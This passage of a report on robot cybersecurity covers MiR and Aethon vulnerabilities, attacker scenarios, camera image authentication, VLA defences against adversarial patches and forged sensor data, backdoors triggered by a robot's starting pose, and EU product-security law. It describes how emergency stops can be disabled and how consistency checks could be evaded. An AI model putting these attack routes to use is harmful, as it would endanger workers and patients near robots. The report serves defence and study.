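Responsibility for security is divided among the same companies. According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *Evaluate cybersecurity*, whoever commissions the robots must ensure that their network is secure. The company's *Product Security* policy, in force since 26 August 2026, invites reports of flaws in the robots, the fleet manager and their messaging interfaces, but generally excludes warehouse management systems, integrators' code and third-party equipment that customers mount on the robots.

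### Foundation models in warehouses

Several companies have announced foundation models for warehouse robots, and the models differ in what an attacker would have to falsify. In February 2025, the American company Figure showed its humanoids sorting parcels and said that Helix, a VLA for these robots, ran entirely on processors inside them. An attacker on the warehouse network would have to break into the robot or alter the scene in front of its cameras, because there would be no images to intercept on their way to a server.

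Amazon announced DeepFleet, a model that helps plan the movements of large numbers of warehouse robots, in July 2025. It was trained on records of where robots were and where they were going, so an attacker who wanted to mislead it would falsify position reports instead of images. Those reports have to cross a network because the model needs data from many robots.

Covariant, whose software controls picking arms, announced a model called RFM-1 in March 2024. It handles text, images, video and robot readings, and can predict how a scene will look after an action. Amazon licensed Covariant's models later that year. These announcements do not show how many warehouses used any of the three models in 2026.

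None of MiR's security advisories mentions a foundation model, but a MiR robot could still carry one because other companies build machines on MiR bases. Enabled Robotics, for example, mounts Universal Robots arms on them. If a vision-language-action model controlled such an arm, it would probably run on the integrator's own computer, and a flaw there would fall outside MiR's reporting policy.

### How the first flaws came out

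Alias Robotics, the security company that later audited Unitree's G1, reported its first findings to MiR on 4 May 2020. It published 14 flaws on 24 June, well before its usual 90-day deadline. According to its article *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs*, it did so because it considered MiR's response inadequate and worried about robots working in hospitals during the pandemic. Alias Robotics also promotes a security product for MiR robots, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

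CISA followed in 2021 with an advisory on ten flaws, *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, which credits Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics. It covers five robot models and the fleet manager in versions before 2.10.2.1. The most severe flaw scored 9.8 out of 10.

### Open ROS interfaces

MiR built its robots on the original ROS. Two interfaces, the ROS master and ROSbridge, accepted connections without a login. ROSbridge lets programs outside ROS, such as a web page with a joystick, exchange messages with the robot.

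CISA warned that an attacker could use these interfaces to control the robot, stop it working or steal data. The attacker could perhaps also have published false sensor readings, but neither CISA nor Alias Robotics describes testing this.

According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-004* (2021), a firewall has blocked access to the ROS master since software version 2.10.2.1. Version 3 disabled the ROS master and ROSbridge interfaces on the fleet manager and made ROSbridge on the robots require authentication.

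The same advisory is unclear about who could reach the interfaces. It describes them as open on the robot's wired connections and on the Wi-Fi network the robot broadcasts, but not on the customer's Wi-Fi. It then warns that someone on the customer's Wi-Fi could still gain access to ROSbridge. The 2019 network requirements may explain the discrepancy. ROSbridge was open on the robot's internal network, and customers who wanted functions such as the manual joystick to work on their own network had to open it there too.

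### Default wireless passwords

Older MiR robots broadcast a Wi-Fi network for setup. Robots that MiR shipped before June 2020 had default passwords for it, and GCVE's *CVE-2020-10269* (2020) notes that these appeared in manuals the company distributed. Someone within Wi-Fi range could join the robot's internal network without connecting to the warehouse's network.

CISA did not count the default network name and password among its ten flaws, but it passed on MiR's instruction to change them. Robots shipped since June 2020 have unique passwords, supplied on a printed sheet. Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-002* (2021) also tells owners to switch the network off after setup, so the danger is greatest where an installer left it on.

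As the advisory says, the wireless flaw does not by itself affect the emergency stop, which a separate safety controller provides. But robots from the same period also had default passwords on the safety controller. Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-007* (2021) acknowledges that an attacker on the internal network could use these passwords to disable the emergency stop, and calls the two flaws together especially critical.

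Alias Robotics adds that the robot would still navigate normally after such a change, making the change hard to notice before an accident. The safety controller would no longer stop the robot when the laser scanner detected someone too close, so the attacker would not have to falsify the sensor data.

### Starting a robot from a USB drive

Robots from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) can boot from a USB drive, so an attacker with physical access could copy or change the data on a robot's disk. *PSA-008* (MiR, 2021) says the company leaves this function on by default because its technical support uses it to restore robots and some customers need it.

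Owners can switch this function off in the BIOS, the program that starts the computer. By default, the BIOS had no password, so a person at the robot could switch the function back on. Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-005* also confirms that the robots do not encrypt the company's proprietary files on their disks.

This flaw could give an attacker lasting write access to the sensor stream if they replaced software that handles camera or scanner data. This is an inference from the access the flaw gives. CISA's scoring is more cautious, rating the threat to data confidentiality as high but the threat to integrity as low.

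### Flaws that version 3.0.0 fixed

A security team at Lockheed Martin later found other flaws in MiR's software. The most serious, CVE-2025-8748, let someone with an account run commands on the computer behind the web interface. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MSA-16* (2024) rates its severity at 8.8 and lists both robots and fleet managers as affected. Version 3.0.0 fixed this flaw and four others, which the company describes in *MSA-13* (2024), *MSA-14* and its wider list, *Security Advisories* (2025).

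| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-8748 | An account | Running commands on a robot or fleet manager |
| CVE-2025-8749 | An account | Copying files from a robot |
| CVE-2025-9225 | An account, and another logged-in user to trigger it | Running a script in that user's browser |
| CVE-2025-9228 | An account with few privileges | Creating notes that only administrators should create |
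| CVE-2025-9229 | No account | Seeing file paths and other details in error messages |

Requiring an account gives a site only limited protection. MiR scored CVE-2025-8748 as needing only low privileges, so a shift worker's login might have been enough to exploit it. MiR products also come with predefined accounts and default passwords, according to Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-003* (2021). If a site never changed those passwords, an outsider on the network who knew them could log in as an authenticated user.

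An attacker who could run commands on a robot could probably reach its sensor data, depending on the web program's privileges. The same flaw on the fleet manager would more likely have given the attacker control of missions for many robots at once. MiR does not specify whether the commands ran with root access.

The flaws are older than their 2025 CVE numbers suggest. MiR first published them in March 2024, and it had already described version 3 in a revised advisory in August 2022. A warehouse that relied on a scanner matching CVE numbers would have received no warning until 2025.

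It is unclear how many robots still run older software. According to Alias Robotics, in 2020 MiR left updates to distributors and integrators and charged for the licence that included updates. A warehouse that had stopped paying its integrator might have kept the old version without knowing that updating mattered.

### What remains affected

Several of MiR's advisories still list all versions of its robots as affected. This sometimes overstates the problem, because the flaw exists only on older robots or disappears when the owner changes a setting.

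| Weakness | Robots still exposed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Default Wi-Fi password | Shipped before June 2020, with the password unchanged and the network on | Change the password and switch the network off |
| Default password on the safety controller | Shipped before June 2020, with the password unchanged | Change the password |
| Default web accounts | Any robot or fleet manager that still has them | Change or remove them |
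| ROSbridge | Any robot, if an attacker is on the customer's Wi-Fi | Install version 3 and secure the Wi-Fi |
| Starting from USB | Any robot with the default setting | Switch the function off and lock the ports |
| Unencrypted proprietary files | All | Restrict physical access |

A default password on the web login also exposes a second interface, which other software uses to control the robots automatically, because that interface's access key comes from the web login. Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-006* warns that an attacker on the customer's Wi-Fi could still exploit this.

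Two newer flaws in PHP, a language used to write many web programs, let an attacker without an account run code on a server. PHP's developers released emergency fixes for the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, on 21 October 2026 (The Hacker News, *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk*, 2026). In late November, MiR was still investigating whether its products were vulnerable, according to its *Security Advisories* page. If they are, an attacker might no longer need a login of any kind.

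### Aethon's hospital robots

A 2022 case shows how much a single fleet server can expose. Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines, meals and linen through hospitals, and a server at each site coordinates them. In April that year, the hospital-security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in this server, which it called JekyllBot:5.

The worst flaw let anyone who could reach the server control the robots without logging in. Another exposed scrambled passwords, a third let an outsider create an administrator account, and the last two let an attacker run a script in the browser of someone using the fleet software.

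Cynerio said that an attacker could watch through the robots' cameras, steer the robots, and interfere with the lifts and doors they use. A person who reached the server therefore had read and command access to the whole fleet. The disclosure did not include write access. As with the vacuums' cloud video, changing the pictures staff saw would not necessarily have changed what the robots used to navigate.

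Hospital robots cross corridors full of patients and visitors, so Aethon's server was connected to lifts and doors that a warehouse might not have. But warehouse fleet managers have the same basic role, and MiR sells its robots to hospitals too. An intruder needed only a network path to the TUG server to exploit its flaws, but also needed an account to exploit MiR's flaw, CVE-2025-8748.

### Three attackers and three protections

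Network separation divides a site's network into segments and uses firewalls to control which machines can connect between segments. MiR recommends it, along with port locks on the robots and restrictions on who can enter the building. The table shows how these measures apply to three potential attackers of a MiR installation.

| Attacker | Network separation | Locked ports | Staff supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
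| Outsider on the internet | Stops an infected office computer from reaching the robots directly | No effect | Little effect, unless robots behave oddly |
| Temporary worker | Stops access from a phone on the staff Wi-Fi | Stop USB drives and cables | Makes it hard to spend time alone with a robot |
| Maintenance contractor | Little effect, because the work requires access | Little effect, because the contractor has the key | Helps only if the supervisor understands the work |

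### An outsider on the internet

An attacker on the internet first has to get into the site's network. CISA advises owners to keep the robots unreachable from the internet, and a firewall that refuses incoming connections is enough to stop a stranger from connecting directly.

The attacker is more likely to start with an employee. Mobile Industrial Robots' *CVE-2025-13819* (2025) describes a flaw in the web interface in versions before 3.7.0. An attacker could send an employee a link that seemed to lead to the robot or fleet manager but opened a fake site, which could then ask for a password.

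If office computers share a network with the robots, the attacker could log in from an infected laptop using the stolen password. On software older than 3.0.0, that login might also have let the attacker run commands on the fleet manager. If the robots were on a separate network segment, the laptop could not connect to them.

The firewall still has to let some traffic through, usually from the warehouse management system. An attacker who took over that system could probably order transports, since that is one of its normal functions, but would not automatically be able to see or change camera images. The attacker could shut down a warehouse without tampering with any sensors by sending every robot to the same aisle.

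Attackers can also gain access through remote maintenance. CISA recommends virtual private networks for this work but cautions that they are only as secure as the devices connected to them. A support technician's infected laptop could therefore let an attacker bypass the firewall. MiR's support link does not add this risk while the customer keeps it switched off.

### A temporary worker

A temporary worker can attack a robot without an internet connection by walking up to it. In 2020, however, an executive at UVD Robots, which builds disinfection robots on MiR bases, told Alias Robotics that he did not see how anyone could hack a robot that had no internet connection.

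A worker who knows the customer's Wi-Fi password could try the default web accounts from a phone. Putting staff phones on a separate network prevents this, but it does not protect an older robot that still broadcasts its own network with the default password, because the phone could connect directly to the robot, bypassing the site's firewalls.

Locked ports stop the worker from starting the robot from a USB drive or plugging a cable into its internal network. If the ports are open, a colleague or the fleet manager may still notice that the robot has stopped carrying goods while it restarts. The worker would have a much better chance on a night shift with only a few people and a charging area out of sight.

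The worker may also have a login, for instance to call a robot from a tablet. Before version 3.0.0, a flaw meant that such an account could have been enough to run commands on the fleet manager. Port locks and a watchful supervisor would not have prevented this. Limited permissions, which normally keep a worker away from administrative functions, would not have helped much either, because the flaw worked with a low-privilege account.

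None of these measures stops the worker from putting up a printed patch or changing the lighting. Supervision is the only one that might.

### A maintenance contractor

A contractor with valid credentials is allowed to do most of what the other two attackers attempt. The contractor can join the robots' network segment, unlock the ports, take a robot out of service and restart it from a USB drive. Restoring a damaged disk and installing an altered one would look much the same to a supervisor.

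This contractor is the most realistic candidate for write access to a warehouse robot's sensor stream. The contractor has time alone with the computer, knows the software and may return to correct mistakes. A program that altered camera frames could stay on the robot for months. But the contractor would also have command access, so would need to alter images only to disguise sabotage.

Individual accounts would help more than locks. If each technician has a separate login with only the permissions they need, the site can disable it when the contract ends and can trace what that person did. MiR recommends reviewing users and permissions, and monitoring the fleet manager's audit logs automatically. The logs might not record someone who booted a robot from another disk, since the robot's normal software would not be running.

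MiR also advises sites to keep backups of the system in a known good state. After a suspicious visit, the owner could restore the robot from one of these, provided the contractor did not make it.

A contractor could also infect robots unknowingly. An infected laptop or USB drive could spread the same program to every robot the technician services, including robots at other companies. Inspecting the technician's equipment might prevent this, but watching the technician work probably would not.

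### Reports of real attacks

No confirmed attack on a warehouse robot's sensor stream is publicly known. MiR's policy gives top priority to reports of ways to alter a robot's perception, but this does not mean the company has received any such reports.

There is also little evidence about other attacks on MiR robots. Radical Notion's *Mobile Industrial Robots A/S Vulnerabilities* counts 12 flaws published since 2020, none of which are in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. It also says that none has a known public exploit, but CISA's 2021 advisory says that exploits were public. Alias Robotics wrote exploits for some of the flaws but released them only through a licensed research product, which may partly explain the disagreement.

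GCVE shows a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit the default Wi-Fi password, as it does for LeRobot's flaw. On 1 October 2026, the forecast was about a 1.4% chance within 30 days, higher than for roughly 71% of scored flaws.

An absence of reports would be strong evidence only if attacks usually became public. Suppose that each attack had a 5% chance of being discovered, correctly identified and reported, independently of the others. The chance of hearing nothing after ten attacks would be:

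0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

After 60 attacks it would be about 0.05. The 5% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a lack of reports is compatible with a few attacks and much less so with many.

The true chance could easily be lower. An altered image may lead to a dropped box or a wrong turn, which staff often see without any attack. They would probably restart the robot and call the integrator, who might erase the evidence by replacing the software. A warehouse that discovered sabotage would have little reason to tell its customers, and MiR asks researchers to keep their findings confidential until both sides agree to publish.

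There may also have been very few attempts. An attacker who wants money can lock the warehouse management system and demand a ransom, which is much easier than altering what a robot sees.

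## Signed images, checks against motion, and product-security law

A contractor who installs an altered program on a warehouse robot may be able to change its camera images without the robot's model detecting the change. To prevent this from going undetected, engineers have proposed that the camera attach to each image a code that reveals later changes, or that a program check whether the images match the robot's movement. European law requires manufacturers to prevent or report some of the weaknesses that give attackers access.

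### How a camera authenticates an image

The standard MIPI CSI-2 link between an image sensor and a processor carries pixels without encryption or authentication (Jang, 2025, *Signing Right Away*), so a device on the camera cable can substitute its own video. The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind CSI-2, has written specifications to prevent this, initially for cars. Its *MIPI Camera Security Framework* lists four, which cover image protection, key setup, standard combinations of settings, and the channel that carries commands to the camera.

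When the system starts, the sensor and the processor prove their identities to each other with certificates or a key they already share. They then agree on temporary secret keys, called session keys. According to MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework*, this step uses SPDM, an existing protocol that draws on TLS.

The sensor uses a session key to calculate a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that depends on the key and on all the data it protects. In simplified form:

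t = MAC_K(n ‖ I)

Here K is the session key, I is the image, n is a number that rises with each frame, and ‖ denotes concatenation. The sensor sends the code t with the image. The processor repeats the calculation and rejects the image if the result differs from t. An attacker with access to the cable who changes a pixel cannot calculate the new code without K.

A message authentication code (MAC) is not a digital signature, though images protected with one are often called signed. Anyone can check a digital signature with a public key, while checking a MAC takes the secret key that produced it. A MAC needs less computation and is enough when one processor has to check images from one camera.

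### Repeated and delayed images

Jang's design includes n, a rising number or a nonce (a value used only once), when calculating each image's code. The processor rejects any frame that repeats a value of n or arrives out of order. Without n, an attacker could record a valid image with its code and send both again later.

MIPI's first Camera Service Extensions specification, from 2021, already had a frame counter, according to Image Sensors World's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Interface* (2021). The counter was meant to detect accidental loss or duplication, and it relied on a checksum with no secret key, so an attacker could have recalculated the checksum. Before releasing that specification, MIPI Alliance had listed replay protection among the security features it planned to add later. The chip-design company Synopsys claims that its product for version 2.0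 protects against replay (Neustadter and Kalra, *Securing Camera Data*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check how, because only MIPI members can obtain the security specifications.

A counter also does not reveal a constant delay. If a device on the cable holds each frame for 0.3 seconds and forwards the frames in their original order, every number and code will be correct. The processor can detect the delay only if it receives the time of capture, protected by the same code, and has a clock that agrees with the camera's.

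An older camera design, in *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018), adds a timestamp and then signs the footage, but only once the footage is complete. That works for evidence from a security camera, but a robot has to decide whether to trust each image before it moves.

### What it costs

The MIPI specifications offer two sets of algorithms. One only detects changes and suits simpler sensors, typically below 2 gigabits per second. The other can also encrypt the images and needs dedicated hardware in the sensor. A modest robot camera falls well within the range of the simpler set, if we assume 10 bits per pixel:

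1280 × 720 pixels × 10 bits × 30 frames per second ≈ 0.28 gigabits per second

A 4K camera with 12 bits per pixel would produce about 3 gigabits per second. The simpler set would deny write access to someone on the cable but leave them read access, because the images stay unencrypted.

Designers can save power by protecting only part of each frame. *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements* (Hawkes and Wietfeldt, 2025) recommends this for systems with strict limits on heat and data, and suggests protecting the more critical parts more strongly. Partial protection would be a poor choice for a robot foundation model. EDPA's patch covered only a small part of the image, so an attacker might need only a small unprotected area.

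The handshake also delays the first usable image after the robot powers on. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes a planned "fast boot" mode with half as many handshake operations. Neustadter and Kalra claim their product does not reduce bandwidth or add delay once images are flowing, but they give no measurements or price.

### Use in robots

There is little evidence that robots use the MIPI protections yet. The Alliance describes them as relevant to machine vision outside cars, and Synopsys lists robotics among its intended markets, but neither names a robot that has them. The protections also apply only to CSI-2 cameras, so a laboratory arm with a USB webcam would need another method.

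The chip maker NVIDIA offers an alternative for robots in its Halos safety system. Its sensor bridge sends camera data over Ethernet and uses MACsec, a standard that authenticates devices and encrypts traffic between them. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is adopting Halos and its computer for detecting people, but NVIDIA does not specify whether Digit's cameras will use the authenticated connection.

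MACsec protects each link separately, so a compromised device between two links could change the images. The MIPI method protects the images from the sensor to the processor. This comparison comes from MIPI Alliance, which has an interest in its own method, but the technical point is sound.

### Changes after the processor has checked the image

The MIPI protection ends at the processor. The robot's software then crops and resizes the image, which changes the data, so the original authentication code can't be used for any later check. An authenticated camera would not stop BadWAM, which makes its changes after that step, or a malicious program that replaces images on their way from the camera driver to the model.

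Jang proposes continuing the protection inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that ordinary programs cannot read or alter. The design is for photographs and video files, which leave that environment with a digital signature. On a robot, the resizing would also have to happen there, and the model would have to either run there or verify a new signature. The signing keys need the same protection. Jang notes that the security company ElcomSoft extracted such keys from Canon and Nikon cameras and could then sign false photographs.

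An Infineon security chip for NVIDIA's Jetson Thor robot computer records which software starts and lets the operator verify that record remotely, according to IoT M2M Council's *Infineon module protects robots from quantum attacks*. This could reveal altered software, such as a contractor's modified disk, if somebody checks the record and knows what it should contain.

### A genuine image of a deceptive patch

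An authentic image can still mislead the model. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026), a real robot arm running OpenVLA succeeded in putting a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl in 19 of 20 trials, but in only five when there was an adversarial patch in the scene.

The camera worked correctly, and nobody changed its images. If it had used the MIPI protections, every frame would have carried a valid code, because the patch really was in front of the lens. The same applies to FLARE's coloured lamp, or to a photograph of an empty corridor held up to a robot. Authentication can establish which camera produced an image and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the scene is what it appears to be.

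### Where the robot should appear in the picture

Jiahao Wang and colleagues' own defence uses information that a patch cannot change. Sensors in the joints measure the arm's position without using the camera. From these readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibrated position, a program calculates where the arm should appear in the image. It then examines the features from the VLA's visual encoder to find where the image looks most like a robot to the model, and measures the disagreement:

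D = √(Σₖ πₖ dₖ²)

The program divides the image into small squares, numbered k. The weight πₖ is the share of the robot-like evidence in square k, and dₖ is the distance from that square to the nearest square where the arm should be. D is small when the evidence lies on the arm. It rises when a patch makes the model detect a "phantom robot" elsewhere, which fits Xu and colleagues' observation that computed patches tend to resemble robot arms. If D exceeds a threshold, the program makes the encoder ignore the suspicious squares.

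This defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the arm completed the task in 16 of them. In simulation, with 100 trials for each group of LIBERO tasks, the defence raised OpenVLA's average success rate under UADA from zero to 64%, close to its 68% without an attack. The defence did not lower the average on clean images, so any false alarms did little harm.

Jiahao Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. On LIBERO-Spatial, patches that evaded it did little more damage than random noise. This is a good sign, but the test covered only one model and variants of one attack. They acknowledge that a patch could instead make the model misjudge an object, such as the bowl, without affecting how it perceives the arm. Their check would probably miss such a patch.

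### ActFovea

Images and movement can disagree even without a patch. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that also looks for old images and unexpected actions. It runs alongside an unmodified VLA and receives the images, their timestamps, the joint readings and each action chunk before the robot carries it out.

ActFovea uses the joint readings and recent actions to predict where the gripper should appear in the images and how it should move. It compares this prediction with the motion in the images and combines the differences into a risk score. If there appears to be a problem it can correct, it prepares a repaired image, runs the VLA on it to get new actions and checks that they look reasonable. If it cannot recover a fresh view, it stops the robot.

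Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with π₀ on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, with 50 trials per task, for a total of 2,000 trials for each method in each condition. They did not tell the program which disturbance they had introduced.

| Disturbance | Success without ActFovea | Success with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| Both camera views run three frames late | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Both cameras repeat one old frame until the trial ends | 3.05% | 0%, but the robot stopped in every trial |
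| A checkered pattern covers part of both views | 49.3% | 90.3% |
| The planned actions drift smoothly off course | 83.1% | 90.1% |

When images arrive late, ActFovea shifts them so that the gripper appears closer to where the joint readings place it. This recovered about 60% of the success lost to the delay. A simpler program, which paused whenever images were old or repeated, completed no tasks because the images were always late.

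When a frame is repeated, the robot should stop because it has no current view. After detecting the repetition, ActFovea allowed an average of two more small actions, while a version without the stopping function carried out about 259. These counts start at detection, so they leave out any movement between the first repeated frame and the alarm.

The simpler program held the robot still in 96.55% of its decisions, but Yu and colleagues classed all 2,000 of its trials as "unprotected failures" because it never formally ended them. A person standing nearby would have been much safer than that label implies.

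**Local overlays.** The large recovery depends on the kind of pattern they used, which was partly transparent and appeared only after a few clean frames. ActFovea estimates the pattern Q and its opacity α, then subtracts it from the covered area P:

X = (P − αQ) / (1 − α)

The result X approximates the hidden part of the scene. With an opaque sticker, α equals 1 and the formula would divide by zero, because the image shows nothing behind the sticker. ActFovea would also have no clean frame for comparison if the patch was there from the start. The 90.3% is therefore weak evidence about printed adversarial patches, which Yu and colleagues did not test.

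**Altered actions.** ActFovea can check the path set by a chunk of actions before the robot follows it. Getting new actions from the model more often worked almost as well, with 89.9% success, and is much simpler. Neither would help if an attacker changed the commands after the check, on their way to the motors, a case Yu and colleagues exclude.

The ActFovea paper reports no false-alarm rate. Without a disturbance, success was 93.0% to 93.8% with ActFovea and 92.6% to 93.0% without it, so false alarms seldom caused a failure, though they may have caused pauses. The paper also doesn't report the added delay. Each repaired image that ActFovea tries requires running the VLA again, so two extra attempts at 0.1 seconds each would add 0.2 seconds. No test involved a real robot or an attacker who knew how ActFovea worked.

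### If the joint readings are false too

Both defences rely on true joint readings. That assumption is reasonable against someone who puts up a patch or fits a device to the camera cable, since neither gives access to the joint sensors. But a malicious program on the robot's computer may have access to both the camera images and the joint readings, and Shen and colleagues used such a program to forge joint readings.

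The attacker's gain depends on how consistent the false data are with each other. Changing only the joint readings would make them disagree with the images and probably stop the robot, which may be all the attacker wants. Replaying old images with the joint readings recorded at the same time would avoid that disagreement, but ActFovea might still detect that the recorded movement does not match the actions it has just approved.

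The attacker could also avoid that by running a simulated arm that follows the new actions and supplies both the readings and the images, so that every comparison would agree. But Shen and colleagues thought it impractical to forge such video live. A motion check would therefore make the attack much harder, though neither Yu and colleagues nor Jiahao Wang and colleagues tested it against false joint readings.

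When the model runs on a policy server, the robot typically sends its images and joint readings over the same connection. An attacker who can alter that traffic could change both before they reach a check on the server. A check on the robot would receive the images before they were altered, so it would miss that tampering. It could catch implausible actions coming back from the server, but protecting the connection with TLS would be the more direct remedy.

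Researchers have paid little attention to false joint readings. Only four of the 58 attack studies listed by Liu and colleagues directly target the robot's record of its own state or its surroundings. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), the model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training. The attacker triggers it by feeding the model the same altered starting pose at every step, wherever the arm really is. ActFovea might detect an arm that moves in the images while its readings stay the same.

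Li and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this type, State Backdoor, which uses an unusual starting pose of the robot's arm as the trigger. If someone physically puts the arm in that pose, the readings are accurate and match the images, so no consistency check would find anything wrong.

### Limits on speed, force and distance

A separate safety controller can reduce harm without identifying which input is false. It measures the robot's speed, the force at its joints or the distance to the nearest person, and slows or stops the motors when a value passes a fixed limit. It does this whether the dangerous command came from a patch, a forged image or an ordinary mistake by the model.

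Speed matters a great deal because a moving object's energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. Reducing the top speed from 1 metre per second to 0.25 cuts the energy of a collision to a sixteenth. It also shortens the stopping distance:

d = vt + v² / 2a

If the controller takes 0.1 seconds to react (t) and the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second (a), the robot needs 35 centimetres to stop from the higher speed and about 4 from the lower one.

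The controller must be independent of the software the attacker controls. NVIDIA's robot computer has a safety processor with its own power, clock and connections, physically isolated from the part that runs AI models. Separate hardware is not enough if others can change its settings, as they could on older MiR safety controllers with default passwords.

Another part of Halos makes safety depend on camera images again. It uses fixed warehouse cameras to watch an area where autonomous forklifts load trailers. Inside a trailer, a forklift's own sensors may mistake the walls for obstacles and stop it. When the cameras show no worker in the area, the system temporarily mutes the onboard protection so that the forklift can work at full speed.

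An attacker who could replace the fixed cameras' video might make an occupied area look empty. NVIDIA's design discards late events and restores the onboard protection if a camera is blocked, disconnected or producing abnormal images. A recording of the same area when it was empty, sent with new timestamps, might pass these checks. NVIDIA describes no test of such an attack. Authenticated cameras would make it considerably harder.

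Limits on speed, force and distance also leave many harmful actions possible. A robot that stays within them can still give someone the wrong medicine, unlock a door, drop a glass or carry a camera into a bedroom. An attacker who only wants to halt a warehouse may benefit from a safety stop.

### Three EU laws

Three EU laws cover security in robots sold in the European Union, but they apply to different products and from different dates.

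| Law | Applies from | Robots covered |
|---|---|---|
| Radio Equipment Directive, cybersecurity rules | 1 August 2025 | Robots with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or another radio that can communicate over the internet |
| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), reporting duties | 11 September 2026 | Almost any robot that connects to a device or network, including older ones |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Industrial arms, warehouse vehicles and most other powered machines |
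| CRA, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Connected robots placed on the market from that date, and older ones substantially modified after it |

The radio rules require a product to guard against harm to networks and, if it handles personal data, to protect privacy. They clearly cover a vacuum or humanoid with a camera and Wi-Fi. The Machinery Regulation generally excludes household appliances such as vacuums, though it may be debatable whether a home humanoid counts as a household appliance. The regulation also excludes machines specially built for temporary research use in a laboratory.

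The CRA is the broadest of the three. It covers hardware and software that connect directly or indirectly to another device or network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. It also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs that service for one of its functions. The law would therefore cover a server-side permission error like DJI's.

### Passwords and updates

The CRA will require manufacturers to supply products in a secure default configuration and protect them against unauthorised access. A password printed in every copy of a manual, or one Bluetooth key shared by a whole fleet, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Under the radio rules, which already apply, the European Commission accepts the EN 18031 standards as a way to show compliance, except for products that let users go without a password.

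The CRA also requires security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. These must usually be free, although a business can agree otherwise for a custom-made product. These rules would make it hard for Unitree to leave a known flaw unpatched in a new EDU robot, and for MiR to continue its reported practice in 2020 of charging for the licence that included updates.

Existing robots benefit much less. A MiR robot shipped in 2019 with a default password does not have to meet the new design rules unless someone substantially modifies it after December 2027.

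### Reports of exploited flaws

Unlike the law's other requirements, the reporting duty applies to older products. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to notify a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, when it learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product or a severe incident affecting the product's security (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

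The Ecovacs incidents of May 2024 would probably have had to be reported if they had happened in the EU under these rules. Even if the intruders used only stolen passwords, they had access to live video from inside people's homes. On the available evidence, the flaws in LeRobot and Unitree's robots would not have triggered the reporting duty, because nobody is known to have used them in an attack. TechTarget notes that the duty excludes ordinary bugs and flaws that the manufacturer patches before anyone exploits them.

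The reports go to authorities, which can delay sharing them with their counterparts in other countries for security reasons, according to the European Commission. Manufacturers must inform affected users, but the public may hear nothing. The duty to report also depends on what the manufacturer knows. The law does not require a search through old products, so if a warehouse restarts a misbehaving robot and tells nobody, the manufacturer would have nothing to report.

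### Sensor data inside the robot

None of the three laws explicitly requires a robot to authenticate the data from its own sensors. The CRA comes closest, because it requires products to protect the data they store, transmit or process against unauthorised changes. That data can include camera images. The level of protection required depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, which might conclude that a short cable inside a closed casing needs no cryptographic protection.

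The Machinery Regulation focuses on physical danger. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record evidence of interference. Its control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. If a separate laser scanner keeps an arm away from people, the images its VLA uses may not count as safety-critical. The argument for protecting images is much stronger for a forklift that mutes its onboard protection based on camera images.

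These duties do not clearly cover a printed patch, because it corrupts neither the data nor the software. A fourth law, the EU's AI Act, does address inputs designed to make a model err, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk.
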